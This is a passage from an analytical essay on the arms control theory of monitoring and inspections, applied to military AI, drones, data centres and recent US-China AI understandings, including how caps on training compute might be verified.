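A modest rise in the speed of arming nearly doubles the detection that X needs. If λ is above about 0.35, even perfect monitoring fails, because Y is too likely to have its new weapon before X can react. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that each period is too short for much arming to happen. That assumption suits battleships and missiles but is less safe for AI, since a government could send new targeting software to thousands of drones before its rival could notice and respond.

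A deal that caps weapons needs less monitoring than one that bans them, because a secret weapon makes less difference to a state that is allowed to keep a hundred than to one that is allowed none. If a cap reduced W − V from 6 to 4 and changed nothing else, the detection needed at λ = 0.2 would fall from 0.43 to 0.18.

### When inspections help the inspector too much

If unilateral monitoring is too weak, Y can invite inspectors in. Were their visits to reveal only whether Y was arming, Coe and Vaynman show, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors may also see where Y's air defences are or how badly its army maintains its vehicles. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition:

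1 + δU − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

U is what X could expect from a conflict after inspecting Y. The terms on the left add up to the least that the two sides must receive to stay in the deal. X needs enough to keep it from exploiting what it has learned, and Y needs enough to keep it from shutting the inspectors out and arming. This sum can't exceed the total value of the disputed issues. In the example with λ = 0.2, U can be at most 5.91. X would get 5 without inspections, so a deal survives only if inspections improve X's prospects by less than about a fifth.

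Suppose that X can detect 20 per cent of attempts without help, and that inspections reduce Y's prospects in a conflict by as much as they improve X's. The next table compares two states that differ only in how much else an inspector learns.

| | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| X's gain in a conflict for each extra 10 percentage points of detection | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Detection X needs | 46% | 66% |
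| Detection Y can safely allow | 100% | 43% |

The open state can reach a deal at any level of inspection from 46 per cent upwards, but the closed state can't reach one at any level. In both cases X needs more detection than the original 43 per cent, because inspections weaken Y and so give it more to gain from new arms.

Coe and Vaynman give several reasons why a closed state has more to lose from inspections. In an open state, journalists have already reported much of what an inspector would see, and private companies with no part in national defence may own the sites. In a closed state, the armed forces are more likely to own them and may also protect the government from its own people. An inspector could learn about corruption, a weak economy or disloyal officers, and that knowledge could help a foreign or domestic enemy. The PLA has several such secrets, judging by the bribery in its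 procurement department and the removal of most of its top commanders.

Closed states also gain less from mutual inspections. China can already learn a good deal about American programmes from budgets and audits, so inspections would teach it less than they would teach the United States. If the trade-off is too severe for either side, no deal is possible.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

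Unilateral monitoring could not have reassured Washington. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and outsiders learned of most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. When American analysts later found little direct evidence of weapons, they attributed this to Iraq's skill at concealment.

Thorough inspections, however, would have endangered Saddam himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was also helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request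 would threaten the regime's security. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to the regime's security.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons. But it was very weak evidence if Saddam would have blocked the inspectors almost as readily without any weapons to hide.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that also draws on the captured records, gives a different main reason. Saddam feared that any new admission would bring more punishment, and he came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever he did. As early as August 1991, he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. On this account, the threat inspections posed to his rule matters most after 1998, by which time the United States had made clear that it wanted him gone.

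Both explanations fit the model. S is a reward for compliance, and if Y is sure that X will never give it, the left side of the first condition is zero however good the monitoring is. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off is too strong, because even harmless inspections might have failed if Saddam expected nothing for accepting them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, the inspectors removed most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities, but they were less successful at convincing Washington that Iraq was disarmed.

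### Warships but not aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one soon "from one source or another". Spies might miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but a small excess would hardly matter. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was already high. The limits held until the mid-1930s.

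The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could call up trained men quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections would have helped, as the victors of the First World War had found when they supervised German disarmament, but Britain refused them. Its Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. France was one of the countries Britain most wanted to hide this from, because Britain had promised to defend it against Germany and the promise would look worthless if French inspectors saw the depleted stores. American officials similarly worried about letting Japan inspect their defences in the Philippines.

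Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, yet it was hiding weakness, partly from a friendly state. The trade-off is worse for closed states, but it can also be severe for open ones.

### The missile talks

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also reveal more American secrets. It judged that the United States would gain more incidental information, because the Soviet system was so closed, but that the Soviet Union would gain heavily in atomic research.

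In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers, but the Soviet Union refused the extensive inspections that the United States called for. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman, American officials privately found the inspections no more acceptable than the Soviets did. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad. A public offer of inspections is therefore weak evidence that a government wants them.

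The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 without inspections. By then the United States could reliably count Soviet launchers by satellite, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

Satellites were not enough to monitor the smaller missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials came to dislike the idea when they considered that Soviet inspectors might see American stealth technology. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal factory.

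In the second round, the negotiators solved the problem largely by limiting what the inspectors could see. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate. It measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister, so inspectors could recognise an SS-20 without learning much about an SS-25.

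Soviet leaders also decided that they had less to lose from inspections than they had thought. In 1986 General Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", but the politicians overruled him. They had concluded that the army was mainly hiding its disorganisation, and that inspections would give Mikhail Gorbachev more control over the army.

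The INF case fits the theory, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it. A leader who wanted a treaty for other reasons, such as saving money, would also have had reason to decide that inspections were harmless. The sensor is better evidence because it reduced what inspectors could learn, regardless of anyone's opinion.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races, but not how much of the spending a milder trade-off would have prevented, which is unknown.

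### A treaty without inspections

In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and that November the United States announced the end of its offensive programme. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text, which dropped the British draft's provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At that time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its programme, which became the largest ever and continued under Russia at least into the 1990s.

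The model explains why the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon can look like one that makes vaccines, so τ was low. The model explains less well why the treaty existed, since it predicts no deal where monitoring is this weak. Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an arrangement that both sides keep, so a signed but broken treaty doesn't count. Their theory can therefore predict which limits will hold, but not which treaties governments will sign. Some governments may sign a treaty because nobody can check it.

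The lack of inspections may have misled Moscow as well. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme. They contend that Soviet officials increased production of weapons-grade anthrax because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same, as reported in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The United States had ended its programme publicly and had a free press, but this apparently did not persuade the Soviet officials. A government used to hiding its own programmes may assume that its rivals' announcements are false too.

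The United States also did not push for inspections once it knew what had happened. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that it opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own work on defences against biological weapons.

### Which technologies escape control

Battleships and anthrax were both dual use in a broad sense, since shipyards also build freighters and laboratories also make medicines. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that what matters is how a technology is dual use, which they measure on two scales.

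Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version needs its own production process, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

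Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. An inspector who examines one of them may also learn about many other weapons and products, so a state risks revealing more by allowing inspections when a technology is highly integrated.

They applied the scales to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Some changed position over time, which gives 29 cases:

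| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, such as ICBMs since 1970. States can agree limits with few obstacles. | 16 cases, such as warships and artillery. Inspections are risky, but states can often do without them. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, such as nuclear and chemical technology. States need inspections and can often tolerate them. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. This is the "dead zone". |

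Nuclear technology is the most instructive comparison. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed intrusive inspections. States accepted them because a nuclear plant is separate from most other military activity, so even an inspector who sees everything in it learns almost nothing about the country's other forces, such as its tanks.

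In the dead zone, a state needs intrusive inspections but can't accept what they would reveal. Between 1978 and 1989, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

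The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe regard as support for their theory because it had such serious verification problems. That is reasonable, but if both missing treaties and a broken one support the theory, it should be clear what would count against it. A treaty on cyber weapons that states verified and kept for decades would be such evidence. There are also only five cases, and how each is classified depends on the researchers' judgement.

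The two scales also complicate the explanation of SALT I, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that Soviet military missiles were moving into underground silos at the time, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. The better satellites and this growing difference probably both helped, since sharper photographs would be of little use if the missiles and space rockets looked the same.

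### Where drones, AI software and data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006, when cheap civilian models began to spread. But "drones" may be too broad a category. A small quadcopter that drops grenades can be identical to one that films weddings, while the jet-powered combat drones that China paraded in 2025 are clearly not civilian products. A limit on the number of large combat drones might work much as the naval treaties did, but a limit on their autonomy would not, because a drone that needs permission to fire looks the same as one that doesn't.

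AI software is the clearest case of this trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because the signs of military use lie inside the code and the same code may run in many other military and commercial systems. This is an extrapolation, since their 24 technologies exclude those that only improve other weapons, as most military AI does. Some military AI may also be easier to identify. A program trained only to recognise tanks has few civilian uses, and an inspector who could test it would probably see its purpose. But the inspector might also learn how to fool it, so the trade-off would remain severe.

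Large data centres are the hardest to classify, and Vaynman and Volpe's list leaves out components such as the microprocessors inside them. The buildings and their cooling equipment take a long time to construct and are visible from space, as Huawei's campus at Horinger shows. But the same chips can run a shopping site and then a war game a few hours later, and an inspector inside might see the secrets of hundreds of customers.

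| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Many uses? | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Often not for small ones; yes for large combat drones | Yes | Whether they are one technology or several |
| AI software | Rarely | Yes | Whether purely military programs would be recognisable |
| Large data centres | The site is visible, but its use is not | Yes | Whether a limit would cover use or total size |

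Whether data centres fall in the dead zone depends on the agreement. They would under a ban on military use. A cap on total compute would be much easier to monitor because it would not require separating military from civilian use, but it would also restrict civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but very expensive.

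*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) analyses how AI, drones and small satellites affect both arms control and espionage. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images could let states do without some inspections, but it could also help inspectors extract more secrets from each visit.

Péczeli (2024) concludes that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but can't limit their development. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest rules about how states use a technology instead of what they own. Other states can see a drone attack on a hospital without inspecting any code, but only after the damage is done.

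### Domestic politics, superiority and distrust

Many accounts attribute failed arms control to domestic politics. Hawks in one capital demand stricter checks than the other side will accept, and legislators reject the result. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections were harmless, governments could accept whatever level would satisfy the most suspicious hawk. This argument holds for hawks who really are worried about cheating, but not for an official who opposes any limit or a legislator whose district builds the weapons. Gorbachev's dispute with his generals also suggests that domestic politics can determine how dangerous inspections appear, in which case the two explanations overlap.

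A state may also refuse limits because it wants to be stronger than its rival. Coe and Vaynman argue that such a state should still prefer to get its advantage at less expense, through a treaty that fixes an unequal balance. The Washington naval treaty did roughly this, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. But the weaker state must agree that it is weaker, and Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both sides know how a conflict would turn out. If the United States and China each expect to win a race in AI, neither will accept the smaller share, even with perfect inspections. Because the military value of AI is so uncertain, the wish for superiority seems a stronger alternative explanation for refusing limits on AI than for refusing limits on battleships.

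The third explanation is that treaties with authoritarian governments are worthless. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, so they have no interest in the stability that arms control is meant to provide. He cites a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating and notes that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

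Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that arms control has never depended on trust. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a prohibited radar, and the United States still negotiated the INF Treaty with it. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that if one state would quickly detect cheating and respond, it doesn't matter whether the other is aggressive.

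The timing of the agreements also suggests that distrust isn't the main explanation. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. They distrusted each other equally in both negotiations, but they could distinguish missiles from space rockets more easily than anti-satellite weapons from repair craft, which they couldn't tell apart. Distrust of dictators also can't explain why Britain refused to let France inspect its stores.

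Trachtenberg's best evidence is the INF Treaty. Inspections under the treaty ended on schedule, and Russia later violated it. The United States detected the violation without inspectors, but Russia did not return to compliance, and the United States withdrew. Monitoring can deter a government only if the government would lose more from the end of the agreement than it would gain from the weapon, and Russia evidently thought it would not.

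## What states have agreed about military AI, and what could be checked

Nearly all the commitments states have made on military AI concern how they will use it, not how much they may own. Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on use for technologies that inspectors can't safely examine. But most of the commitments are short and vague, and none provides for inspections. Their value depends on what they require and on whether anyone outside the government could notice a breach.

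### From Lima to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said so before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step towards dealing with a long-term risk. The agreement was also easy to make, since a leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up the power to decide when to use them.

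In May 2026 President Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments discussed a protocol on AI safety. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributes some of the momentum behind the talks to Anthropic's Mythos model. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools from China while its telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed. That gives Beijing its own reason to want rules on cyberattacks and crisis communication, though Lee expects it to speed up its work on AI agents too. The visit ended without a finished protocol. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, Xinhua reported.

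Xi's visit to Washington that September had a more practical result. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the software in an American drone mistook a Chinese patrol boat for a target, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing couldn't tell from the message alone whether this was true, and a government that wanted to test its rival's reaction would have reason to falsely report a malfunction.

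### What Bessent described and what Xinhua published

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

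The Chinese account of the meeting, published by Xinhua, does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua does not report that the two leaders agreed to this, but it does report that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The PLA's news site carried the same text, so the soldiers who would have to follow a rule on human involvement would not have learned of one there.

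Xi may have accepted Bessent's version in private but preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise, perhaps unintentionally. A small discrepancy in vocabulary makes the second explanation more plausible. In September, CBS News reported, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and "superintelligence" only for Trump's.

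Even on Bessent's account, the two versions he gave would permit very different things:

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "No major military operation" |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic defence shoots down a missile | Breach, if taken literally | No breach |
| A general orders an invasion, and thousands of drones then choose their own targets | Breach | No breach |
| A program on a foreign network decides when to shut down a power grid | Breach | Depends on what counts as "major" |
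| An officer approves 300 targets in an hour, or one every 12 seconds | No breach | No breach |

The United States has used automatic ship defences for decades and is unlikely to have promised to give them up, so the narrower version is probably closer to what American officials intend. That version would allow almost everything that Russia and Ukraine now do with drones. Neither version defines "involved". If "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models, the small program inside a drone may fall outside both versions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

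Bessent described an AI understanding between Trump and Xi that does not include Russia. Vladimir Putin also met the two leaders in China, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the AI understanding in writing.

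### Declarations and summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree that their armed forces should test AI systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also included human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised text of November 2023 does not. The declaration is not legally binding and has no procedure for checking whether states comply.

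The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Each has ended with a nonbinding document:

| Summit | States endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

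The states that endorsed the 2026 document include Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. They affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also called for states to share information about how they oversee such weapons, where national security allows. The United States refused to endorse the document, probably more because of the change of government in Washington than because of the text, since the Biden administration had endorsed similar principles and written some of them itself. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

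Ukraine endorsed the principles even though a country at war has more to lose than most from a rule that slows its drones. Its government either thinks the principles are compatible with what its forces already do or expects no one to hold it to them.

### The votes at the UN and the decision in Geneva

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Two democracies, the United States and Israel, voted against it, as did three of the world's most closed states, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. China did not vote against it. In December 2024, under Biden, the United States had supported a General Assembly resolution on the same subject, which passed by 166 votes to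 3. How closed a government is does not reliably predict its vote, though it may better predict whether the government would later let anyone check its conduct.

General Assembly resolutions can't compel states to negotiate. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have not adopted a new protocol since 2003. Løvold describes the proposals before the November conference. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

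On 21 November, the members gave a group of government experts two years to draft "an international instrument" but put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion.

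Both judgements are reasonable. The experts now have a text to produce and a deadline, but the states that oppose a treaty can still veto it in 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, as states did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the armies that worry its supporters most.

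### Who could see a breach

A promise can affect a rival's plans only if the rival would eventually notice that the other side had broken it.

| Commitment | What a breach would look like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Software that can order a launch by itself | The few people who run the command system |
| The channel for AI incidents | A government hides an accident or ignores a call | The rival, if it noticed the accident or made the call |
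| Human involvement in major operations | Software starts an attack | Commanders and programmers; the victim sees only the attack |
| Testing under the Political Declaration | Troops receive a system that nobody has tested properly | Testers; in open states, also auditors and legislators |
| A future rule on autonomous weapons | A drone attacks with no person in control | Its unit, and perhaps engineers who recover the drone |

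The incident channel is the easiest to check, because an unanswered call is a visible breach. The Pentagon has reported a refusal before, saying in February 2023 that China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is among the hardest to check. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could let a few officers in a bunker order a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the leadership. The public abroad learned of it only in 1993. By most accounts, a person still had to order the launch, but outsiders could not have known if the system had been fully automatic.

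Human control is hard to verify because it consists of software settings and orders, which an army can change in an afternoon, even after keeping its promise for ten years. An inspector could confirm that every drone required human approval on the day of the inspection, but not that the requirement would still be in place the next day.

Inspectors might still be able to check attacks afterwards. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record but immediately deposit a hash of it with an international body. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. If inspectors later asked for the record of a particular attack, they could use the hash to check whether the army had altered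 the record since depositing the hash.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the records. Suppose that 5 per cent of a unit's attacks had no human approval and that the records showed this accurately. If inspectors checked 30 attacks at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. But a state that wanted to cheat could program its drones to record a false approval at the moment of attack, and the hash would not expose it, because a hash can reveal only changes made to a record afterwards. The method is therefore most useful to a government that wants to discipline its own forces. It could also help two governments that both intend to comply but worry that their units will make mistakes.

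### Why large training runs are easier to count

A limit on the training of large AI models would depend on things that take up space: chips, power supplies and buildings. The computing that goes into a model is roughly

C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p is the most operations each can do in a second, u is the share of that maximum achieved in practice, and t is the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40 per cent is a typical value for u. Suppose two states agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. These are the times that different sites would need to reach the limit:

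| Site | H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden room of servers | 1,000 | About 80 years |
| Huawei's Horinger campus (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 81,000 | About a year |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | About 14 times Horinger | Less than four weeks |

To break this limit, a state would need tens of thousands of chips and well over 100 megawatts for most of a year. During that time, satellite images, electricity records or defectors could reveal the site. The limit would therefore be much closer to the naval treaties than to a promise about drones in how easily other states could check it.

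A rival would need to be confident that the AI systems it knows about stay within the rules, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this distinction in a discussion of American commitments.

Inspectors could begin checking the known systems with a register of chips. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record the serial numbers there and later ask to see some of the chips. If a state had registered a million and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who asked for 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. They would then need to know what the remaining chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally store a hash of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the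 whole run, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to see whether the results matched the stored hashes. They might be able to do this on a computer that the developer controlled, so the model would never leave the building.

The second assurance is harder to provide, because the register helps only if it is complete. A state that makes its own chips could leave some off the register, and China makes a growing share of its own. Smugglers can also move foreign chips to buyers who never declare them. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centres might require rather invasive tracking of a country's computing power. They also say the methods for checking what a model can do are fairly new, and expect them to work poorly when the developer wants to keep its techniques secret.

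Designers could build chips that enforce a limit by blocking certain uses. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such design might take several years to develop. A closed state would also have to trust the designer. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspicions that someone could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely, so under a treaty that required such features, Beijing would have to accept what it had complained about.

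The limit in the agreement would also become less strict over time. If better methods halve the computing needed to train a given model each year, then after three years developers could use 10²⁷ operations to train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. The limit would not cover the use of existing models, and developers can improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem. It also would not affect the drones in Ukraine, because their software takes far less computing to train.

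Governments have promised human control of attacks, which outsiders can hardly observe, but have promised nothing about training runs, even though outsiders could partly count them. This is not surprising, because a limit on training would restrict the commercial technology that both governments want to lead. Bessent insisted that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with that competition. The American rule on Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the meeting.

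### Showing restraint without inspectors

A state may be able to reassure its rival by making a sacrifice that the rival can see for itself. Patell and Guest ask how the United States might do this if other governments feared that powerful AI would let it end their existence as independent states. They worry that a government with this fear might attack first. They are not sure that AI could ever give one country such a large advantage, but a government might act on the fear even if it was mistaken.

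They divide costly signals by when the state pays and whether its later conduct changes the price:

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, often bit by bit | No | Maintaining a base in an ally's country |
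| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving assets with a third party |

Sunk costs work badly as signals here, though they work in many disputes because only a government that cares a great deal will bear them. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 10 to any American government, and that an aggressive one also expects to gain 5 by crushing its rival later. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to send a signal that prevented the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 15. The aggressive government would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it made. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

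Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain. If a state would gain 5 by breaking its promise, a loss of reputation worth 8 would be enough to deter it, but not if AI raised the gain to 50. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The penalty may also shrink as the gain grows, because a country that no longer needs its allies has less to fear from their anger. American voters, too, might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

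They add that a government's aims can change. If each new administration had a 20 per cent chance of being aggressive, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one of the next three was. China has some evidence for this worry, since within two years the United States went from supporting a UN resolution on autonomous weapons to opposing one, and from endorsing the REAIM principles to declining to endorse them.

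Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make a promise not to attack more credible by placing a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use the chips remotely, but if it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. The stock might have to be enormous to outweigh what an aggressor could gain, and a state strong enough to defeat its rival might also be able to retake the chips by force. Patell and Guest regard the idea as speculative and far from anything the US government would now consider.

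Their nearer-term proposals are mostly about American institutions. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, and the Pentagon could stop using the "waived" status that lets it tell only a few legislators about its most secret weapons. The wording of any new law would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, which might exclude a rapid attack by AI systems. New rules for AI weapons could also convince a rival that such weapons were nearly ready, a risk similar to the one Ding describes for safety warnings.

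These signals can help even if they only partly persuade a rival. Suppose Beijing saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. Multiplied together, these give a 6 per cent chance of destruction. If American restraint cut the last figure to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 3 per cent, and Beijing would hold back if it were willing to strike only above 5 per cent. Patell and Guest make the same point without numbers, and it is the main reason they think restraint deserves consideration.

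The paper discusses only the United States, and a closed state would have fewer ways to bind itself to a promise. Xi could announce that the PLA will always keep a person in control of its drones, but no legislature or court could make it hard for him to reverse that decision. Keeping chips abroad would constrain either government equally well, but China has fewer to spare and has been trying to depend less on foreigners for computing power. Promises about ordinary weapons have better prospects, provided that the rival can verify what the state has given up, because a state would gain much less from breaking a promise about drones than from world dominance.

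### The case against AI arms control, and some replies

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States should not seek agreements on AI at all. In their view, the United States and China compete in AI because both countries want world orders that are incompatible with each other, and no agreement on the technology can change that.

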